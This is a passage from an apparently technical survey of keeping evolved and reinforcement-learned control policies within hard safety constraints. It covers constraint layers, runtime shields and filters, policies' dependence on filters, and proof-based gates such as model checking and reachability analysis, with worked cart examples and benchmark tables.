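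Min and Azizan tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles at low cost. The violations in the table are totals over a trajectory, and the computing time is for the whole test set.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 421.92 | 157.62 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480.10 | 6.92 | 0.22 |
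| DC3 | 480.21 | 6.86 | 15.71 |
| HardNet | 518.85 | 0.00 | 2.71 |
| Hand-designed controller with barrier correction | 948.32 | 0.00 | 579.29 |

DC3 corrects a network's output in repeated small steps, which may stop before the output satisfies the limit. HardNet's cost was about 8% higher than the penalty policy's, but 45% lower than the hand-designed controller's, which ignores the obstacles until the barrier condition corrects it. In Min and Azizan's sample trajectories, the penalty and DC3 policies appeared to avoid the obstacles. They still violated the barrier condition, which requires more than avoiding collisions.

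The zero violations depend on Min and Azizan's assumption that the vehicle's dynamics are known exactly. They trained the networks by gradient descent, but the projection would work the same way on an evolved network. Either kind of network trains with the layer in place and may never learn to avoid the obstacles without it, so deploying the network alone would remove the guarantee.

### POLICEd RL

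Bouvier and colleagues designed POLICEd RL for systems whose equations are unknown but whose response to an action can be observed, in a simulator or on the robot itself. The constraint is a linear limit on the state, Cs ≤ d. The method defines a buffer just below this limit, made up of the states where Cs is between d − r and d. A trajectory that starts in a safe state must cross this buffer before violating the constraint, so a policy that always pushes the state away from the limit inside the buffer is enough to enforce it.

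Checking this for an ordinary neural network would require testing many points in the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues instead make the network affine there, meaning the action is a fixed matrix times the state plus a constant. They do this with POLICE, an algorithm by Balestriero and LeCun. A network built from ReLUs or similar units is already affine in pieces, and POLICE adds a calculated bias to each layer so the whole buffer falls within one piece. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

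The theorem uses a number ε, which bounds how far the effect of the true dynamics on Cs departs from that of some affine system inside the buffer. If the policy makes Cs fall at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner of the buffer, no trajectory that starts in a safe state, and remains in the state space under consideration, ever reaches the limit. The proof has three steps:

1. At each corner, Cs falls at a rate of at least ε under the affine approximation, because the approximation is off by at most ε.
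2. The policy and the approximate dynamics are both affine, so the same holds at every point between the corners.
3. The true rate differs from the approximate one by at most ε, so Cs cannot rise anywhere in the buffer, and the state cannot cross it.

Take a cart whose policy sets the speed directly, so that the position limit has relative degree one. The buffer runs from 1.8 to 2 metres, and ε is 0.1 metres per second. If the policy moves the cart inwards at 0.3 metres per second at 1.8 metres and at 0.5 at 2 metres, both rates exceed 2ε and the condition holds. Because the controller acts in time steps, the buffer must also be at least as wide as the cart's largest outward move in one step. At 3 metres per second and 50 steps per second, that is 6 centimetres. (The numbers are an illustration.)

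Mutation affects this guarantee differently from HardNet's. If the software recalculates the added biases after each mutation, the offspring is still affine in the buffer, but it may push the cart the wrong way, so the search has to recheck the corners for every candidate. This is quick for the cart's two corners and feasible for a box-shaped buffer with ten state variables, which has 1,024 corners. Some corners lie on the limit itself. A simulator can start there safely, but on real equipment the check would mean trying an untested policy at the very end of the track.

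Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε from data, and the theorem holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the smallest valid value. A larger estimate is safer but makes the corner condition harder to satisfy, which hampers learning.

They tested POLICEd RL in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a robotic arm with seven degrees of freedom. They report that on the arm it outperformed all the methods they compared it with, in both constraint satisfaction and reward. A follow-up by Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extends the method to constraints like the position limit of a cart whose policy sets the acceleration. The affine region then has to absorb the system's momentum before the system reaches the limit. The tests used an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. The proof again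 covers only deterministic systems, so it doesn't guarantee that the cart will stay within its limit under random gusts.

### Mutations that only favour safety

Some mutation operators are called "safe" but don't guarantee that a policy will satisfy a safety constraint. In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2018), Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley use the word for mutations that don't destroy what a network has already learned. The method estimates how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs and makes smaller changes to weights with stronger effects. If the parent reliably runs the cart off the track, a mutation that is safe in this sense will tend to preserve that behaviour.

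*Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini and Amato, 2022) adapted this idea to favour safer policies. The algorithm stores the states in which a reinforcement learning agent incurred a cost. It periodically takes a random batch of these states, calculates the average size of the gradient of the outputs with respect to each weight, and divides the random change to that weight by this sensitivity. If one weight has a sensitivity of 4 and another 0.5, a random change of 0.1 becomes 0.025 for the first and 0.2 for the second, and each then shifts the output by about 0.1 in the unsafe states.

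The mutation tries different actions near these states in a random direction, so it is roughly as likely to make the cart brake later as earlier. The selection step then pushes the agent towards safety by replacing it with a mutated copy if the copy earned at least as much reward at a lower cost. Like any other selection rule, this step can miss rare violations, because it compares averages over a limited number of episodes.

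Marchesini and Amato report that, on a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot, their method earned about as much reward as CPO at significantly lower cost. A Lagrangian method stayed within its cost limit on the same task but never learned to walk.

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a further check before a mutated policy replaces the agent. The designer writes rules such as "if a hazard is too close in front, turn or move backwards", and the algorithm estimates how often each candidate would break them. Exact verification was too slow to run during training, so the algorithm runs the network on sampled inputs and treats the smallest and largest outputs as the limits of what the network can produce. The estimate is not a proof, because an unsampled input can produce an output outside those limits.

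Three such rules covered about 98.7% of the unsafe states the agents visited, and the whole method added about 4% to the training time. Marchesini and colleagues left the check out for the four-legged robot, because writing rules for it is difficult without knowing how its joints move. Their method's costs were similar to those of constrained reinforcement learning and its rewards were higher, but the costs were not zero, so it doesn't enforce a hard constraint either.

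### Limits that cannot be built in

Limiting a policy's outputs does not by itself limit the states it later reaches. The tanh layer keeps every motor command at or below 2, but a policy that always commands 2 still drives the cart from a standstill at the centre off the end of the track in about 1.4 seconds. To prevent this, the action limit must account for where the cart will be several steps later, as the runtime filters in the next section also must.

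Building in a constraint also requires a formula or at least a simple description of it. Surry and Radcliffe give the example of a limit on the pressure on a wing, where a fluid-flow simulation computes the pressure. They consider closed operators impractical in such cases, and repair and decoders typically impossible.

Designers can instead build in a stricter limit that does have a formula. If engineers know that the pressure stays low enough below a certain airspeed, they can cap the airspeed. This excludes some good policies that fly faster without overloading the wing, and it relies on the engineers being right about the link between airspeed and pressure. Similarly, if the cart's designer has no formula for when the wheels slip, they could assume weaker braking throughout, say 1 metre per second per second instead of 2. The cart then has to allow twice the stopping distance at every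 speed, even when the track is dry.

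## Blocking unsafe actions while the policy runs

Like the correction layers in the previous section, a runtime filter stops unsafe actions before they reach the motor, but it sits outside the policy. Mutating the policy therefore doesn't change the filter, and a search can use the same filter for every candidate, whether network or program.

The filter protects the cart from the first trial onwards. But each candidate's score reflects the policy and the filter working together, so a high score no longer shows that the policy is safe on its own.

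### Masks, shields, backup controllers and barrier functions

An action mask suits a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The network gives each action a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces* (Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson, 2023) uses a mask with a 1 for each safe action and a 0 for each unsafe one, and adds the mask's logarithm to the scores. This adds 0 to the scores of safe actions and lowers the scores of unsafe actions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero.

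The table shows a cart that is close to the end of the track and moving outwards. (The scores are an illustration.)

| Action | Score | Probability without mask | Mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.2 | 11% | 1 | 31% |
| Coast | 1.0 | 24% | 1 | 69% |
| Accelerate outwards | 2.0 | 65% | 0 | 0% |

The probability of accelerating stays at zero no matter how mutation changes the scores, as long as the scores are finite. If the mask forbids all three actions, the softmax divides zero by zero and the policy has no action to take.

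For actions that can take any value in a range, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes transforming the policy's output so that it always falls in the safe set. If the only safe commands for the cart were between −2 and −1, the software could map the policy's whole output range, from −2 to 2, onto that interval.

A shield can derive the mask's ones and zeros from a model of the system and a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "always avoid the end of the track" or "eventually reach the loading station". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses formulas that combine both kinds of statement. The method first computes the winning region, the situations from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability one. The shield then allows an action only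 if every situation that could follow is in that region.

If the formula contains only "avoid" and the sensors show the exact state, the calculation can be simple. The software deletes the bad states, then keeps deleting states in which every action might lead to a deleted one, until none are left to delete. If the sensors leave the state uncertain, Carr and colleagues' shield tracks all the states the system might be in. For example, if a position sensor can be off by 5 centimetres, the shield has to allow for the cart being 5 centimetres closer to the end than the reading.

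The model used to build the shield must list every possible transition, but it doesn't need their probabilities. For "avoid" formulas, it may also include transitions that never happen, which can only make the shield stricter. If it omits a possible transition, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

The simplex design combines the policy with a backup controller and a monitor. The monitor predicts the result of the policy's action and lets the action through if the predicted result is safe. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. It is usually worse at the task but keeps the system safe. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses this design for a pendulum that must stay within 1 radian of upright. The monitor simulates the policy's action for one step, then the backup controller for up to 100 more. It accepts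 the action if the simulated path stays within the limit or returns to the range of permitted starting states.

A filter of this kind can be a very short program. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω. The program calculates a backup command, κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω, and uses it whenever the policy's command differs from κ by more than 0.59. An earlier method, VRL, predicted the next state and checked it with a fourth-degree polynomial. Across eight control systems, Shi and colleagues' shields reduced the time overhead by a factor of 2.2 compared with VRL's and intervened 1.5 times less often on average. They report that the shields corrected every unsafe command.

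Filters based on control barrier functions, which the previous section introduced, choose the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. They apply small corrections early, whereas a simplex filter waits until the last moment and then switches completely. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filtered system may repeat the same cycle forever, drift away without limit or come to rest in the wrong place. For instance, a vehicle might stop permanently in front of an obstacle between it and its goal. For linear systems, Chen and colleagues optimised the controller and the filter together, which removed some of these unwanted resting points in simulation while keeping the system in its safe set.

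### A safe action must always remain

All four kinds of filter require every allowed state to have at least one available action that leads to another allowed state under every permitted disturbance. Control engineers call a set of states with this property control invariant. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield built only from an "avoid" formula may block every action, so their shield also requires that the system can still reach its goal.

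A filter that looks only one step ahead can violate this condition, much like the filter in the first section that checked only the cart's present position. Suppose the track is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 metre per second per second. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs v²/2a = 0.25/2 = 0.125 metres to stop. A filter that checks 0.02 seconds ahead sees it move only 0.01 metres. With 5 centimetres of track left, the filter predicts that 4 will remain and lets the policy carry on. It first intervenes when less than 1 centimetre is left. Even under full braking, the cart then runs between 11.5 and 12.5 centimetres past the end. (The numbers are an illustration.)

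A filter that looks T seconds ahead at the current speed covers the braking distance only up to a speed of 2aT, which is 4 centimetres per second for a single step and 1 metre per second for half a second. To work at every speed, the check has to include the braking. The filter can use the braking-distance rule from the first section, plus a margin for the distance the cart covers before the next check. Or it can simulate the backup controller until the cart stops, which takes 25 steps from 0.5 metres per second.

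The condition is easy to misstate. Hamilton and colleagues' formal definition of a control invariant set requires only that some action keep the next state within the limit, and the cart with 5 centimetres left meets it. Their pendulum filter is stricter because it also follows the backup controller for up to 100 steps.

### Evolving policies behind a filter

Robinette and colleagues added filters to a genetic algorithm. Some runs used a mask, and others used run time assurance, in which a filter monitors a controller and can override it. Their run time assurance filter was a simplex design with a one-step check. The algorithm evolved a population of 30 small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 16 nodes, for up to 500 generations. A candidate's fitness was its reward in a single episode, with a penalty whenever the filter acted. With a mask, the penalty applied whenever the mask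 blocked at least one action, so a candidate lost points for getting close to the limit even if it didn't try to cross it.

The experiments used three families of tasks: balancing a pole on a cart that had to stay within a distance b of the centre, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and filling a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. For comparison, Robinette and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using the same filters. They trained with five random seeds but tested only the policies from one seed, for 500 episodes in each setting.

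In 47 of the 48 combinations of algorithm, filter and task, 100.0% of the policy's actions were safe. The exception was the policy evolved under run time assurance on the narrowest cart task (b = 0.25), which scored 158.5 out of 200 points and acted safely 96.1% of the time. A policy evolved with a mask on the same task scored all 200 points and took no unsafe actions.

Robinette and colleagues don't state whether the filter was active in the test episodes or what caused the 96.1%. If the filter was off, the policy had probably relied on it to keep the cart near the centre, and the remedy would be different training. If it was on, the filter failed, perhaps because its one-step check intervened when the cart was already moving too fast to stop, and the remedy would be a better filter.

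Rounding the percentages can also hide violations. Robinette and colleagues describe a plot in which a PPO policy trained with a mask crosses the limit in the task with b = 1.25, yet they report 100.0% safe actions for that setting. Both can be true because 500 episodes of up to 200 steps contain up to 100,000 actions, so almost 50 could be unsafe and the figure would still round to 100.0%.

### Why policies come to depend on a filter

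During a search, errors that the filter corrects don't lower a policy's score unless the designer adds a penalty. Suppose candidate A brakes in time without help, while candidate B accelerates outwards on every trip until the filter brakes for it, and would crash on its first trip without the filter. If the filter brakes at the last safe moment, B reaches the loading station sooner and makes more deliveries. Neither candidate leaves the track, so every selection rule that compares reward and recorded violations ranks B higher.

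Dependence on the filter can also develop when it brings no advantage. If the filter always brakes in time, a mutation that destroys A's own ability to brake doesn't lower its score, and that ability can disappear from the population in the same way as the wet-track braking described earlier.

Hamilton and colleagues tested for this by training 880 reinforcement learning agents, using ten random seeds in each of 88 experimental settings. They used the algorithms PPO and SAC on the pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. A docking spacecraft has to arrive slowly and obey a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. They compared five ways of training and tested each finished agent for 100 episodes, with and without the filter.

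The table gives their PPO results for docking with the filter that simulates the backup controller. Success means the spacecraft docked, and violations are the average number per episode without the filter.

| Training | 2D success, filter on | 2D success, filter off | 2D violations | 3D success, filter on | 3D success, filter off | 3D violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 | 35% | 27% | 149 |
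| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1.0 | 81% | 79% | 0.9 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 | 50% | 44% | 152 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| Filter, training on corrected action | 2% | 0% | 90 | 3% | 0% | 15 |

In the two-dimensional docking task, agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked in 92% of episodes when the filter was on and 34% when it was off. These averages combine agents that depended on the filter with others that didn't. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence varied with the random seed, so a designer who trains a single agent with a filter can't tell in advance whether it will depend on the filter. On the pendulum task, PPO agents trained with the filter did equally well without it, except for those trained on corrected actions.

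The agents in the first row never trained with a filter, yet their success also fell, from 73% to 27%, when the testers turned it off. The drop from 92% to 34% therefore doesn't prove that the filter damaged the agents. Neither group had a penalty, so neither had much reason to learn the speed limit.

Even the best agents were unsafe on their own. Without the filter, agents averaged at least 0.88 violations per episode in every PPO docking setting, including those with the other types of filter. An agent can therefore dock reliably and still break the constraint about once per episode.

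### Penalties, corrected actions and fading out

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a filter and penalising violations if the search is allowed to break the constraint in simulation. If every trial has to be safe, they recommend training with a filter and penalising interventions. In the table, this second method worked in three dimensions but not in two, possibly because the penalty was too small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points, while successful docking added 1. The two-dimensional agents needed 108 interventions per episode on average, so they lost only about 0.11 points. Without a filter, breaking the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1 points per step. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

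The type of filter also mattered. Hamilton and colleagues tested a simplex filter and a barrier filter, both using a precomputed safe set, again in two-dimensional docking with a penalty for interventions. When run without a filter, agents trained with the simplex filter averaged 1.2 violations per episode, compared with 153 for those trained with the barrier filter. They explain that a simplex filter leaves the agent more freedom to explore because it acts only at the last moment.

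An evolutionary search can penalise interventions too. It can treat the number of interventions as the recorded violation V and use Deb's rules, which then rank a candidate that never triggers the filter above one that does. Interventions are easier to detect than crashes because the filter records them before anything breaks. But selection can still miss candidates that need the filter only once in a thousand episodes.

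When training on the corrected action, the algorithm records the filter's action as if the policy had chosen it. PPO docking agents trained this way almost never succeeded, even with the filter. The violation count in the last row is low only because their episodes were short. In three dimensions, episodes lasted about 15 steps, with a violation at every step. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way and run without the filter stayed within the limit for an average of 65 of the 200 steps. Hamilton and colleagues think that the filter's corrections near the limit kept the agents from exploring. PPO is also designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, but the filter chose the corrected actions. SAC, which can learn from other policies' actions, did not have this problem on the pendulum.

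*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends more narrowly that the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward, should learn from the executed action, because that action produced the result. A genetic algorithm that uses only the total score of an episode has no equivalent step.

Designers can also phase out the shield. Carr and colleagues trained policies with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. They counted violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode, and averaged the counts across six grid-based tasks.

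| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

Fading out greatly reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. Because it lets some forbidden actions through to expose the policy to their consequences, it is unsuitable for a physical cart. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too restrictive and the states it avoids are undesirable but not critical to safety. Removing it can also simplify a formal analysis of the policy.

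*CBF-RL* (2025) supports combining a filter with a penalty. It compared training with a barrier filter, a reward term for safety, both, and neither. Policies trained with only the filter did well while the filter was active but much worse without it. In the paper's test example, only the policy trained with both reached its goal without a filter.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) removed both the filter and the penalty from training. Its policies choose an action and how long to hold it before taking the next measurement, and longer intervals require less communication. Without the filter and penalty, the average interval over three seeds fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a planar quadrotor. The experiment shows that training benefited from the combination, but it can't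 separate their effects.

Haroon and colleagues also replaced the filter with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same safety check. With the penalty, the best saved policies broke the constraint in up to 35% of cases, while they reported no violations with the filter. They prove only that using the backup controller never moves a linear approximation of the system further from its resting point, provided the motors don't reach their limits. They note in an appendix that this doesn't by itself keep the angle within its threshold. For a three-dimensional quadrotor, the condition for the proof fails at the chosen time step, so the filter ran without a guarantee, though the trained policy never triggered it in the tests.

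### Keep the filter, or test without it

The first option is to never run the policy without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues for using the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. Its filter searches for an action that is close to the policy's proposal and that a learned safety critic accepts. If it finds none, it uses a learned fallback policy. The filter is therefore only as reliable as the critic and the fallback policy.

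Keeping the filter need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an ordinary algorithm, trained in an environment where every action passes through a safety filter, can still find the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The result applies to the policy and the filter together, so it doesn't cover how the policy behaves without the filter.

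A permanent filter can also respond to changes that the policy never encountered in training. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass in the cart-and-pole task by 30%, the filter acted in 13.91% of steps, compared with 0.04% under normal conditions, and the system remained stable. An engineer who had removed the filter because it almost never acted would have lost that protection. Operators can also use a rise in interventions as a sign that the equipment no longer matches the model.

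The second option is to release the policy alone, which requires testing it with the filter off. A designer can do part of this testing safely with the filter on. Until the filter first intervenes, a filtered episode is identical to the one the policy would have produced by itself. If the filter is correct, it therefore intervenes at least once in every scenario where the unfiltered policy would crash. Suppose it intervenes in 3 of 500 simulated episodes. Only those three could have ended in a crash without the filter, and the designer can rerun them in the simulator with the filter off to see which do. Detecting rarer failures takes far more episodes, as the section on certifying neural policies explains.

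A test without the filter is useful even if the filter stays, because filters can fail too. Suppose the filter fails on one trip in 10,000. Candidate B, which relies on it every time, then crashes once in 10,000 trips. If candidate A needs the filter on only one trip in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, it crashes once in ten million. They are not independent if both read the same position sensor, since a slipping wheel can mislead the policy and the filter at the same moment. (These numbers are an illustration.)

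## Proving small policies safe before they are tried

A proof gate keeps an unsafe policy from running at all, whereas a runtime filter lets it run and corrects its actions. Whenever mutation produces a candidate, a program uses a model of the system to try to prove that the candidate can never break the constraint. If the proof succeeds, the candidate goes on to its trial runs. Otherwise, the search discards it. Mutation can still produce unsafe candidates, but the gate rejects them before they run, while ordinary selection has to run a candidate before rejecting it.

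### Evolved state machines for a spacecraft

Greenwood and Song (2002), in *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies*, proposed a safety check that new strategies must pass before being tried on spacecraft that have to adapt to faults or unforeseen conditions. New instructions from Earth will probably arrive too late, and there may be no suitable formula for scoring a strategy in simulation. The spacecraft would therefore test each new strategy on its own hardware, which a bad strategy could damage.

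The policies in this proposal are finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed list of internal states, each with its own outputs, and rules that pick the next state from the sensor readings. The safety property is a formula in computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can describe every possible future. A model checker, a program that tests a finite system against such a formula, works backwards from the error states:

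Y₀ = all states that violate the property

Yᵢ₊₁ = Pre(Yᵢ) ∪ Yᵢ

Pre(Y) is the set of states from which at least one input leads into Y in one step. Once a round adds nothing new, Y contains every state from which an error is possible. The machine is safe if none of its starting states is in Y.

Suppose the cart has an arm for setting down parcels, and the motor must never run while the arm is lowered. The formula is AG ¬(motor on ∧ arm lowered), where AG means "at every point of every possible future". The table shows two candidates that both start in Wait. (The machines are an illustration.)

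| State | Motor | Arm | Next states, candidate 1 | Next states, candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Off | Raised | Wait, Load | Wait, Load |
| Load | Off | Lowered | Load, Drive | Load, Drive |
| Drive | On | Raised | Drive, Wait | Drive, Reset |
| Reset | Off | Lowered | Wait, Drag | Wait, Drag |
| Drag | On | Lowered | Drag | Drag |

For candidate 1, Y₀ contains only Drag. Reset can lead to Drag, so Y₁ contains Reset and Drag. No other state leads to either of them, so the calculation stops. Wait isn't in the set, so candidate 1 passes. Reset is dangerous, but the machine never enters it.

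In candidate 2, a mutation makes one of Drive's transitions lead to Reset instead of Wait. Y₁ is the same as before, but Y₂ adds Drive, Y₃ adds Load and Y₄ adds Wait. Wait is the starting state, so the gate discards the candidate. A trial run would have revealed the fault only if the sensor readings had happened to lead the machine through Load, Drive and Reset to Drag.

The check is fast because its running time grows linearly with the size of the machine and the length of the formula. Greenwood and Song note that model checkers had already handled systems with hundreds of thousands of states, and that control strategies tend to have far fewer states. But their two-page paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how many mutated machines would pass the check or whether good strategies would be among them.

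The paper's guarantee is also limited because the state machine fully describes the controller but doesn't model the spacecraft. Greenwood and Song acknowledge that model checking can't guarantee safety if the model leaves out details of the physical system. They argue that their method avoids this problem because the state machine describes every aspect of the control strategy, with nothing "abstracted out". In the cart example, however, the proof shows only that candidate 1 never commands the motor to run while commanding the arm to stay lowered. If the arm jams in the lowered position, the cart will still drag it along the track.

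The five-state machine can't express the track limit, because none of its states includes the cart's position. To prove that the cart stays within the limit, engineers would have to combine the machine with a model of the cart. If they divided the four metres of track into 1-centimetre cells, and speeds from −3 to 3 metres per second into steps of 1 centimetre per second, they would get 400 × 600 × 5 = 1.2 million combined states. The model would also have to include every cell the cart could reach from anywhere in its current cell, or rounding could hide a crash. A spacecraft that has just had an unforeseen fault may no longer match any model engineers built before launch.

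### A robot that must stay clear of a moving barrier

Johnson's *Genetic Programming with Guaranteed Constraints* (2002) includes a fact about a simulated robot's surroundings in the proof. The robot has to stay close to a moving target in a square arena 200 units wide, while always remaining to the right of a moving barrier. The barrier can move up to 5 units per time step. Eight sensors detect the target, and another measures the distance to the barrier.

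Each candidate is a program of 20 statements, which the robot executes at every time step. A statement increases or decreases the robot's x or y position, either always or only when a sensor reading meets some condition. At each step the program earns 50 − d points if the distance d to the target is at most 50 units, and nothing otherwise. The score is the total over 50 training cases of 1,000 steps each.

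The evaluator runs the program to measure this score, but it checks the barrier constraint without running it. It uses interval analysis, which goes through the program line by line and records the smallest and largest change in x that the lines so far could cause. An unconditional statement shifts both numbers, but a conditional one might not take effect, so the interval has to cover both outcomes. If the program is certain to move the robot more than 5 units to the right whenever the barrier is close, the barrier can't catch the robot.

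The table follows a short program for a robot close to the barrier. (The program is an illustration.)

| Statement | Smallest move so far | Largest move so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 to x, five times | 5 | 5 |
| If sensor 3 is active, add 1 to x | 5 | 6 |
| If sensor 3 is inactive, add 1 to x | 5 | 7 |

The guaranteed move is 5 units, which isn't greater than 5, so the program fails the check. A sixth unconditional step would raise the guarantee to 6, and the program would pass.

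Because the check uses the barrier's top speed, the proof covers the robot and the barrier together. It also holds at any time step, not just the 1,000 in a training case. But the distance that counts as "close" has to be large enough. If each of the 20 statements can move the robot one unit to the left while the barrier moves 5 units to the right, the gap can shrink by 25 units in one step. Johnson ran a second interval analysis for robots farther from the barrier but doesn't explain how its result affected the search.

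The result of the check for robots close to the barrier affected the search in three ways:

1. The algorithm multiplied a program's score by 3 if the guaranteed move was above 5, and by 1.8 if it was between 0 and 5.
2. Elitism, which copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, chose the fittest proven program. It chose an unproven one only if the population contained no proven program.
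3. The algorithm never reported an unproven program as a success.

Only the third rule enforces the constraint. Suppose an unproven program scores 500,000 and has a guaranteed move of 3 units, while a proven program scores 250,000. The multipliers raise the unproven program's score to 900,000 and the proven program's to 750,000, so the unproven program is more likely to become a parent. The bonus makes the search more likely to find provable programs, but if the algorithm returned the highest scorer, that program could be unsafe. With the third rule in place, a badly chosen multiplier can only slow the search or leave it with no program to return.

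In six runs, the number of proven programs rose over the generations until the search was exploring almost only proven programs. The best one scored 1,195,559 before the multiplier, 31% more than the 910,091 scored by a basic handwritten program. This is one simple task with a weak baseline, but it shows that requiring a proof can still allow good policies.

Johnson let unproven candidates run, which was harmless in simulation. On a physical robot, the same analysis could come before the first trial, since it doesn't need to run the program. If the whole first generation failed the check, the search could rank the programs by how far their guaranteed move falls short of the required one, and breed from the closest without running them.

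### Safe candidates that fail the proof

The program in the table above is in fact safe. Sensor 3 is always either active or inactive, so exactly one of the last two statements takes effect and the robot always moves 6 units. The interval analysis misses this because it treats the two conditions as unrelated. Such analyses are conservative, meaning they never pass an unsafe program but reject some safe ones.

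This is the right kind of error for a hard constraint, but it makes the search lose good policies and drift towards programs that are easy to prove safe, such as those with many unconditional moves. A more precise analysis could check each of the 256 combinations of the eight target sensors separately. It would accept the program in the table but take up to 256 times as long.

### Reachability analysis of neural policies

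A neural network can't be checked line by line, but similar methods can bound its outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise proofs from multi-step ones. A step-wise proof covers a single decision, for example that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. Even this problem is NP-hard, and the time that exact methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A step-wise proof also doesn't establish where the robot will be ten steps later.

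Multi-step proofs mostly use reachability analysis. The software starts with a region that contains all permitted starting states. It uses the network and a model of the system to calculate a region that is certain to contain every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this up to the time horizon. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that period.

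The regions are usually larger than necessary. Suppose that at some moment the cart can be in one of two states: 1 metre from the centre and moving outwards at 1.5 metres per second, or 1.8 metres from the centre and moving at 0.5. Under full braking it would stop at about 1.56 metres in the first case and 1.86 in the second, both on the track. A rectangular region around the two states also contains a cart at 1.8 metres moving at 1.5 metres per second, which would stop at about 2.36 metres. No cart is ever in that state, but the software can't rule it out. Splitting the region into smaller pieces helps, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. (The numbers are an illustration.)

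Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four current tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on up to 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table lists four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | What had to be proved | Result |
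|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes. | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | The robot avoids an obstacle for 6 seconds and reaches its goal. | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 seconds and CORA in 412. JuliaReach could not. |
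| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | The aircraft reaches a set altitude range and stays there, within a 5-second horizon. | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach could not. |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | The spacecraft obeys a distance-dependent speed limit for 40 seconds. | CORA and JuliaReach could not prove it. |

A conservative gate can reject a correct controller. For the quadrotor, a gate built on JuliaReach would have discarded a controller that two other tools proved correct, because JuliaReach could prove it only for a range of starting positions and speeds one hundredth as wide. The docking controller may also be safe. It looked stable in CORA's simulations, but the region CORA calculated grew too large to prove it safe.

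A search has to repeat the proof for every candidate. If each candidate took as long to check as the benchmark controller, checking 20,000 one after another would take JuliaReach less than three hours for the cruise controller. For the quadrotor, it would take CORA almost eight days and CROWN-Reach more than two years. If unsafe trials in simulation are acceptable, designers can score the candidates there and prove safety only for those about to run on real equipment.

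Training can also make a policy easier to prove safe. The navigation benchmark has a second controller of the same size, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved this one safe in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the standard controller.

Newer tools can prove more cases, though the same two benchmarks remain difficult. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER in *Closing the Loop*. It can split regions at any time step instead of only at the start. They tested it on 12 benchmark instances that model motion in discrete steps, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The requirement held in eight instances, and CLIPPER proved six of them. No tool could prove the other two, the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

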